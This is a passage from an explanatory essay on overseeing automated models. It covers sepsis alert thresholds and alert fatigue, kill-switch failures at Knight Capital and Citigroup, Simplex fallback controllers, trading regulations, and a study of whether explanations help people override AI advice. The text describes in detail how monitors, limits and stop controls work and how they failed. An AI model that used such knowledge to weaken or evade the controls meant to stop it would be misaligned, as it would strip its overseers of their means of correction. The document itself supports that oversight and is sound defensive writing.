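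At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 11%, and flagged 21% of all hospital visits, including emergency visits that ended without admission. That was about 250 flagged patients a day over the 168-day study, of whom about 29 had sepsis. If each check takes ten minutes, the nine hospitals would need about 42 hours of staff time a day. The figures also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues report positive predictive values of 7% and 6% under two other standard definitions, though not necessarily at a threshold of 9.

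### What false alarms do to attention

The cost rule applies to each alert separately, which assumes that staff have time for all of them and take the last as seriously as the first. When staff are short of time, the effective threshold is the score of the last patient they can get to, which may be well above the rule's threshold. Alerts below that score still take up staff attention, because someone has to sort through them.

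False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to later alerts. Suppose a low threshold catches 80 of 100 real cases, but false alarms have worn staff down and they act on only half of the alerts, so 40 patients get help. If a higher threshold caught 60 cases and staff acted on 80% of the alerts, 48 patients would get help. The higher threshold is better here, but the cost rule would not show this because it does not account for unanswered alerts.

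The strength of the effect in practice is less certain than its reputation suggests. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. But many of these overrides may be correct. At one academic medical centre in the review, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and rebuilt it with stricter criteria, which cut the alerts by 75%. Even if the cut removed only insignificant alerts, about 8 of the remaining 12 per admission would still have been insignificant.

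Clinicians can also have a good reason for an override that the software doesn't account for. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of the drug. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had used such a drug before and 4% of those for other patients. Presumably they reasoned that patients who had tolerated the drug could keep taking it, but the figures do not show whether they were right.

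In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient. Some may never have done so, but overriding an alert with a plan to follow up isn't the same as ignoring it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) therefore warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue.

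Better evidence of fatigue would be clinicians responding less as alerts increase. The 2025 review cites a study in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per patient visit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The British study looked at a single point in time and relied partly on nurses' own reports. Nurses with more alerts probably also had sicker patients and less time, so false alarms may not have caused their lower vigilance.

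The remedy depends on whether the problem is workload or false alarms. A more accurate model that fires just as often should restore trust if the problem is false alarms, but if the problem is workload, it will help less than a model that fires less often. The evidence does not separate the two, though a higher threshold usually reduces both.

Outside hospitals, people who face too many alerts cope in similar ways. Ndichu and colleagues describe security analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts or skim them by the software's severity rating, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings.

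### Does answering an alert help?

An alert threshold is worth setting only if patients do better when staff respond to the alerts. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learned sepsis model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly were less likely to die than those whose alerts took longer to be confirmed.

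The study didn't assign prompt responses at random, so it can't show that responding promptly saved patients. Clinicians may respond fastest when the signs are clear and the treatment is obvious, and slowest when the case is puzzling or the ward is overwhelmed, and those patients might do worse anyway. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression at the bedside. The study also compared fast and slow responses to the same system, so it provides little evidence about whether hospitals with TREWS do better than hospitals without it.

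In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS. The agency found the device "substantially equivalent", meaning comparable to one already on the market (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026), which is a lower standard than proof that the device saves lives.

Randomised evidence is stronger, though it mostly concerns other systems. In a trial in Saudi Arabia, 45 hospital wards with about 60,000 adult patients started using sepsis alerts at different, randomly chosen times. According to NEJM Journal Watch, an alert went to the nurse and the doctor if a patient had at least two of three warning signs, and staff were trained to respond. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on. The alert was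 a simple checklist rule, so the result supports alerting with a planned response more than any particular model. Other trials had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) lists one randomised study of machine-learned sepsis monitoring with lower mortality and another with no material effect.

A different design compares patients just below the threshold with patients just above it. At Stanford's hospital, the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that predicts whether a patient will suddenly get worse, triggered an alert when it reached 65. Patients just below and just above 65 are nearly identical except that only the second group sets off the alert, so the alert probably caused any jump in outcomes at that point. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*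 applied this design to four general medicine units, in a study of 9,938 patients according to The Hospitalist. Patients just above the threshold were less likely to need an escalation of care, such as a transfer to intensive care.

The study provides evidence about patients at the threshold, who are the ones a hospital needs to consider when deciding whether to move it. If an alert still helps patients who score 65, lowering the threshold to 60 might help a few more, provided the team can handle the extra alerts. The study doesn't provide evidence about patients who score 30 or 90.

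### Graded thresholds: notify, restrict, stop

Setting several thresholds instead of one allows a less disruptive response to start early and a more disruptive one to wait for stronger evidence. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a hospital system that sorts patients by the Epic Deterioration Index into green (below 30), yellow (30 to 59) and red (above 60). The rapid response team gets a phone message only when a patient is in the red group.

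The same idea applies to alerts about a model. The responses might be notifying the team that runs it, restricting it (for example, by requiring a second person to approve each output) and stopping it. Suppose these responses have the following costs, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if the model is sound | Cost if the model is failing | Cheapest when the probability of failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
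| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | below 2% |
| Notify | 1 | 51 | 2% to 20% |
| Restrict | 10 | 15 | 20% to 75% |
| Stop | 40 | 5 | above 75% |

The boundaries come from applying the cost rule to each step up. Restricting the model rather than notifying staff adds 9 to the loss if the model is sound and removes 36 if it is failing, so the boundary is a 9 / (9 + 36), or 20%, probability that the model is failing. Stopping has the highest threshold here because stopping a sound model causes a large loss. That loss would be smaller in a hospital with a good fallback, which could therefore set a lower threshold for stopping.

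Another way to cut false alarms is to wait until a signal has lasted for some time. If random noise pushes a reading over the threshold in 5% of minutes, an alarm that sounds at once gives a false alert about every 20 minutes. An alarm that needs three such minutes in a row gives one about every six days, but sounds two minutes later. In practice the gain is smaller, because noise tends to persist from one minute to the next, as it does when a sensor is loose.

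Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, combined grading with a rule of this kind. Their model issues a warning whenever its hourly score passes 0.5, and an alert after three warnings within five hours. They suggest that staff watch the patient more closely after a warning and start treatment after an alert. On test records, moving from warnings to alerts raised the positive predictive value from 82% to 96%, but lowered sensitivity from 93% to 88% and cut the typical notice before sepsis from six hours to four.

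Half the patients in that test had sepsis, which raises the positive predictive value of any alert. When Gupta and colleagues used a test set in which about 7% had it, the positive predictive value of the alerts was 70%. For warnings alone, it works out to about 27% at the same prevalence. Two hours is still a long time to wait for that improvement, since Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with 4% higher mortality. Keeping the early warning as a prompt for closer observation recovers some of that time without treating everyone who triggers it.

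How long a system can safely wait depends on how quickly harm can occur. Three hours may be tolerable on a hospital ward, but one second can be too long on the road. For example, an Uber test car that held back its emergency braking to avoid false alarms killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Muting repeated alerts also reduces their number, but it carries a different risk. Wong and colleagues estimated that silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though not the share that were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule made the model much worse at telling which patients were about to develop sepsis. The chance that it ranked such a patient above one who was not fell from 62% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. They attributed this to patients who later develop sepsis often setting off a false alert early on, which mutes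 the alert that would have come in time. A hospital could avoid some of this by letting a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during the eight hours.

### Who should choose the values, and when to change them

The vendor can suggest a starting value, but it can't know how much harm a false alarm does on a particular ward. Catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Epic's suggested 25 would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. One value may not suit a whole hospital system. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

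Deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm means weighing patients' safety against staff time. Missed cases and false alarms often affect different people, since nurses deal with the false alarms, while a missed case harms the patient and whoever has to answer for it. A group that includes both sides is more likely to make this judgement sensibly than either would alone. Before it decides, it can run the model silently on local patients, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did, to see how many alerts each threshold would produce and how many would be correct.

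The threshold should be reassessed after an update to the model or a change in patient mix or staffing, because each changes the calculation behind it. The 2026 review of nursing data recommends tracking how many alerts each role receives, how quickly staff respond, why they override and what happens to patients afterwards, rather than a single override rate.

Some bad alerts are not caused by the threshold. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder for doctors to check the medicines that a new patient takes at home. It fired when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part, so the fix was to change its timing.

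## What should a kill switch stop, and what takes over?

Once the evidence justifies stopping a model, a person or an automatic control has to stop it. The designers of a kill switch have to choose how much it stops, what triggers it, who has the authority to use it, how far it depends on the system it stops, whether that system stays off until someone resets it, how to test the switch, and what has to happen before the system runs again. They also need a fallback to take over. Share trading has some of the best-documented failures, because regulators investigate them and publish the details, sometimes with timings to the second.

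### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes its failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges.

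SMARS had an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped sending child orders when the customer order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

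In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

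At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. These were in effect alerts about the model, and they included the name of the faulty function. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

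When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused flag, ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no control connected the limit to the router. The monitoring tool displayed positions without their limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already. It raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

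The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Restoring the previous version is a common fallback after a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault.

By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7% of their value. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about one second.

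Knight's design failed at the trigger, because the router had no automatic shutdown and staff had no guidance on when to disconnect it by hand. Knight knew how to build an automatic trigger, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they broke their profit-and-loss limits. If a similar cut-off had stopped the router at $2 million, even a 7% loss on that amount would have been about $140,000.

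### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later a trader in London made a typing error at Citigroup, which had many more controls in place to catch it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the events in a *Final Notice* (2024). The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. One of the usual tools for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system and entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar amount. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a sale of $444 billion across 349 stocks.

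The field the trader checked should have displayed the true value, but a price feed had failed and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore read −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stopped an order and the trader could not bypass it, so it worked as an automatic override of one output. A soft block was only an alert, which the trader could dismiss. *Final Notice* (2024), from the British bank regulator the Prudential Regulation Authority, reports 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks. The warnings appeared in a single pop-up with 18 lines visible. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

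One of the soft blocks was meant to catch this mistake by firing when the whole basket of shares was worth more than $100 million. It did fire, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because price data was missing, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the total value of the basket.) A last confirmation box then displayed the remaining total, about $196 billion, so missing data can't explain why the trader clicked "OK" on it.

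| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The selling algorithm limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day, as designed. It had still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, by the time the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares excluding Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

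The trader, rather than the staff assigned to watch for such errors, discovered the mistake when a screen showed a large negative position that should have been positive. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and escalated none of them. While the market fell, the covering staff phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

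The main failure was that Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, and none capped the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had had a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket, and Citigroup added one there eleven days after the incident.

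A $4 billion cap is still loose for a desk that meant to sell $58 million. The same mistake on a $500,000 sale would create a basket worth about $3.8 billion, which the cap would allow. Citigroup therefore also needed its new, tighter limits for single stocks, including one it cut from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Choosing the scope and the trigger

How much a kill switch should stop depends on the fault. At Knight, each child order looked ordinary, so a check on single orders would have let most of them through. The problem was the number of orders, so the control had to act on the whole function, for example by comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. At Citigroup, the orders were wrong both individually and in total.

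A good kill switch therefore lets its user choose how much to stop. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says a firm might respond to an alert by stopping one order, stopping an algorithm for one share, market or client, stopping the algorithm altogether, or withdrawing from the market. CQG's commercial trading system similarly lets users cancel waiting orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and requires them to confirm the choice, according to its *Emergency Controls* help page.

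A narrow stop keeps more useful work going, but it only works if someone knows which part is at fault. Knight's staff didn't know, partly because the account that was filling up held trades from several sources. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to stop a lot and narrow the stop later. Knight's router carried about 1% of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have been expensive, but probably far less so than leaving it on.

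A kill switch also has to cover outputs the model has already sent. Orders waiting at an exchange can still trade after the program that sent them has shut down. In a hospital, a risk score may stay in a patient's record, where staff and other software can use it, after the model that wrote it has been withdrawn.

Whether the trigger should be automatic depends on how fast harm builds up. A committee had time to decide when to pause Michigan's sepsis alerts, but Knight's router caused harm too quickly for that. A system that can do damage in seconds needs automatic limits, plus a manual control for faults that nobody foresaw.

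People sometimes loosen the thresholds on automatic triggers. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 incident. During that incident, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

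### Authority and independence

Different people can hold the powers to stop a system, change its limits and restart it. Stopping should usually be the easiest, since a needless stop can be reversed, but the harm from stopping too late often can't be undone. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), which covers trading venues run under the BrokerTec name, sets out how a customer, the venue, a clearing house or a regulator can start a cancellation.

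Limits should be hard to change. ESMA recommends that the risk and compliance functions take part in any revision of a hard block. It does not count a limit as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-value limit in one system 985 times without the approval the bank's policy required.

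A hospital or bank that rents its model may find that only the vendor can turn it off. ESMA recommends that contracts let the firm suspend an outsourced algorithm unconditionally, without the vendor's consent or help.

A kill switch has to work when the system it stops is failing, which is hard if the two share parts. At Citigroup and Knight, the fault also impaired the controls meant to reveal it. At Citigroup, one missing price feed disabled both the figure the trader checked and the warning about the basket's total. At Knight, the volume of trades slowed the tool people were using to monitor them.

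Under ESMA's guidance, a trader's monitoring needs an independent second check by someone who doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. ESMA rules out the head of the trader's desk. It also rules out the IT department, which it considers to lack the necessary powers and tools. At Knight, the technology team handled most of the response to the failure. A final safeguard can come from outside the firm, such as a trading venue cancelling a member's orders when the member's own system can't.

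### Staying off, testing and switching back on

After a stop, a system can either restart by itself when the trigger clears or stay off until someone resets it, which engineers call latching. Citigroup's price control latched, so a suspended share stayed suspended until staff released it. Prices tend to recover once a large seller stops, so without latching, the recovery could have cleared the trigger and let the algorithm resume selling, pushing the price down and starting the cycle again.

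With latching, a person has to restart the system, which is useful only if that person knows why it stopped. Latching also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one keeps the system off until somebody deals with it. A low-stakes system with a noisy trigger may do better with an automatic restart after a delay, and a rule that it stays off after, say, the third stop in an hour.

Testing has to cover the whole path from trigger to fallback. Citigroup tested its trading systems only one at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority thought that following a bad order through all of them could have exposed the gaps. ESMA recommends retesting an algorithm when a firm changes its kill switch logic or alert triggers. It also expects firms to test their limits before using them and after any event that casts doubt on them. EU rules require firms to test that their systems can handle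 twice the highest volume of the past six months, and such a test might have shown that Knight's monitoring tool slowed down under load.

Tests carry risks of their own. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using test data. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices in the real market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's procedures but did not ask whether other systems could go wrong in similar ways.

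Before a system runs again, someone should have found the cause, dealt with whatever the failure left behind and checked that the limits would catch a repeat. It is better to write these conditions down in advance, because there will be pressure to restart. A staged return helps, for instance running the model silently, then with a person approving each output, then normally. But the stages have to include the situation that caused the failure. Knight had introduced its new code in stages over several days without revealing the fault, because the orders that triggered it did not begin until 1 August.

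### When stopping is not safe

Many people picture a kill switch as the red emergency button on a factory machine. That button works because a machine is usually harmless once it stops. Engineers distinguish between cutting the power immediately and using it to brake the machine first, because a heavy blade keeps spinning without power. A gripper that needs power to hold its load may drop it when the power is cut. The button stays pressed until someone releases it, and releasing it does not restart the machine.

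Stopping a trading system leaves its positions in place. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to get rid of $6.65 billion of unwanted positions while their prices moved. A full stop can also block the trades that would reduce the danger. The Citigroup trader was selling shares to balance a client's trade, so cancelling all the desk's orders would have left the bank exposed to that trade until someone placed the right order. A trading kill switch should therefore still let people place orders, within strict limits, that only shrink existing positions.

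Stopping part of a transaction can be worse than stopping all of it. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because they were over its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase and resubmitted it in two parts, but only the first part, 2 million shares, got in before the closing auction ended. They didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

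When a clinic loses a tool, the problem develops more slowly. In a made-up example, nurses who screen every patient themselves find 60 of every 100 sepsis cases, and with a model they find 80. If the ward stops its own screening while it uses the model, switching the model off may leave it finding only 40, because it has lost the habit of screening and perhaps the staff time. Real hospitals also come to depend on these models, as did the four health systems that could not pause the Epic model to test its successor.

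A silent failure is worse still, because staff may assume that no alerts means nobody is ill. So a hospital that deactivates a model should tell everyone who relies on it and have a simple replacement ready that staff have practised using. For sepsis, a checklist of warning signs like the one in the Saudi trial would be enough.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

When stopping is unsafe and no person can act in time, engineers can add a simpler backup controller. This design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s and is the best-known form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system's safety while it operates. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned model that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the system. A fallback controller keeps the system safe, though it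 may perform worse. A decision module chooses between them.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, by means simple enough for engineers to verify. It doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up but can't complete a mission.

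*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones, and the decision module relies on this distinction. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within those limits from that state onward. Every recoverable state is admissible, but some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

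In each short time step, the system does the following:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out where that action could leave the system by the end of the step.
3. If the system would still be recoverable, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes control while it can still succeed.

Take a cart moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

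*v*² / (2*a*) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The decision module checks ten times a second. Between checks the cart could travel 2 metres, and if the complex controller accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would grow by 1.2 metres. The module needs a margin of 3.2 metres, so it has to switch to the brakes when the wall is 43.2 metres away. The cart then stops in time whatever the complex controller was doing.

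If the switch comes one second late, only 23.2 metres remain, and the cart hits the wall at about 47 km/h. This sensitivity to delay is the design's main weakness. The monitor must trip while recovery is still possible, so it can't wait for clear evidence that something has gone wrong. As with any alert threshold, there is a trade-off: a larger margin protects against delay but interrupts the complex controller more often when nothing is wrong. A better fallback eases this trade-off. If the brakes could slow the cart by 8 metres per second every second, it could stop in 25 metres, and the complex controller could safely stay in charge for longer.

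Simplex has a big advantage over the monitors that watch a model's inputs, errors or explanations, because its decision module only has to check whether the next action would put the system beyond rescue, not whether the model is failing. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) therefore argues that Simplex gives protection even when the complex controller has bugs.

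*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that protection is guaranteed only if the fallback and the decision module both run correctly, and that the original design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If a computer fault stops the complex controller, the decision module and the fallback, nothing takes over. The decision module can also have bad information. If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian and both controllers use the same cameras, the module will calculate that the road is clear.

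Proving in advance that the fallback is safe can also be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks made while the system runs, so the fallback can itself be a neural network or another controller that is hard to verify. In their case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks need a reliable model of how the aircraft moves and enough computing power to finish within each time step.

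That requirement limits where Simplex can be used. Engineers can calculate a cart's stopping distance, but nobody has an equation for whether a patient is still recoverable. Trading is somewhere in between, because a firm can treat the largest position it could sell off at a bearable loss as the edge of its recoverable states and set its automatic cut-off well below that size.

A person is a poor fallback in this scheme because the handover takes time. If the cart relied on a driver who needed five seconds to take over, the alert would have to fire 100 metres earlier. That is why some automated cars can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, when no one responds.

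### The rules for trading algorithms

The main rule in the United States is the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. According to SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), these brokers must have controls that block duplicate orders, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, counted in total for each customer and for the firm. If any electronic system is involved in carrying out a trade, these checks must run automatically before the order goes out.

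The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, even if it uses another company's software. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Under the rule, the broker uses its business judgement to set the size of the limits, but SEC staff expect it to be able to justify them.

The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but in practice it covers some of the same ground, because the SEC found that Knight had violated it partly by lacking procedures for responding to such an incident. Exchanges also provide their own kill switches. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange widened its floor brokers' ability to set pre-trade limits and "Kill Switch Actions" in March 2026.

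EU law explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of a technical standard known as RTS 6, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, they must be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. They must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order; without that information they couldn't cancel selectively. Britain kept the same wording after leaving the EU, in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

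RTS 6 also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages and on repeated automatic trades. Firms must monitor their algorithms in real time, both through the trader in charge and through an independent risk function. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA interprets these requirements as making hard blocks mandatory. It strongly recommends soft blocks, and says that dismissing one should take a deliberate action, such as retyping the order's details. Limits must apply to the customer's whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into, and a running total must stop an algorithm from looping. These last two requirements would have caught Knight's fault, and retyping the order would have given the Citigroup trader another chance to notice the mistake.

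The briefing is not binding. It grew out of regulators' 2024 review after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened on the morning of Citigroup's mistaken sale. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but these varied and were not always robust. AI trading systems fall under the same rules as other algorithms and are, for now, outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act.

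Trading venues need a kill switch as well. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and can't do it itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or a regulator has suspended trading.

The failures at Knight and Citigroup happened despite existing rules. The market access rule already applied to Knight. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, much less than its trading loss. Citigroup's fines from the two British regulators came to about £62 million, more than it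 had lost on the trade.

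## Do explanations help people decide when to override?

Hard blocks and kill switches deal with failures that break a preset limit, but most wrong outputs don't break one. A sepsis score that is too low, for example, looks like any other score and is used unless the person reading it objects. Developers often add an explanation to help that person decide whether to override the score.

The argument that explanations help people decide when to override a model has four steps, and each step assumes something. For example, the lead inspector might learn from an explanation that the model picked a house mainly because its owner pays bills online.

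1. The explanation shows what the model relied on. This assumes that it describes the model accurately, which some methods fail to do.
2. The inspector takes it in. This assumes enough time and interest to read it, and enough training to understand it.
3. The inspector sees that the reason is a bad one. This assumes that the inspector knows what does matter, and that the model's mistake is visible in its reasons. A model that goes by the age of a house has a good reason and can still be wrong about that house.
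4. The inspector overrides the model and visits another home. This assumes that an output with a bad reason behind it is probably wrong, and that the inspector's own choice is likely to be better.

If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, the inspector would catch only about 41% of the model's errors.

### Why team accuracy is a misleading score

A person who gets advice from a model can reach the right answer by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice. If an explanation merely makes the model more convincing, people will follow more of the correct advice but override less of the wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. People who do well by accepting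 whatever an accurate system suggests are only complying with it.

The table shows four invented groups that each make 100 decisions with a model that is right 75 times. In the last column, the groups follow and override the model at the same rates, but the model has deteriorated and is right only 25 times.

| Group | Correct advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice overridden (of 25) | Right decisions | Right decisions once the model has deteriorated |
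|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 | 12 | 62 | 53 |
| Explanations that persuade | 57 | 10 | 67 | 49 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 50 | 17 | 67 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 75 | 25 |

Two of the groups score 67, but only one has become better at catching errors, and it would do far better than the other if the model failed. The group that never overrides has the highest score while the model works. Reporting only team accuracy doesn't show which group has become better at catching errors.

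### The used-car experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of right answer in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or assessed a used car, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings, shown with photographs and specifications, were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had determined the right answers.

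The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, which the researchers queried three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Within each half, 60 people got a short written explanation with every verdict they saw and 60 did not, which made four groups. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Participants weren't told during the task whether their decisions were right.

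| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions, the preregistered measure, by about 3 percentage points. All of that gain came from people following the model more often when it was right. As a group, participants who got explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%. The drop in overrides of wrong advice could be due to chance. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

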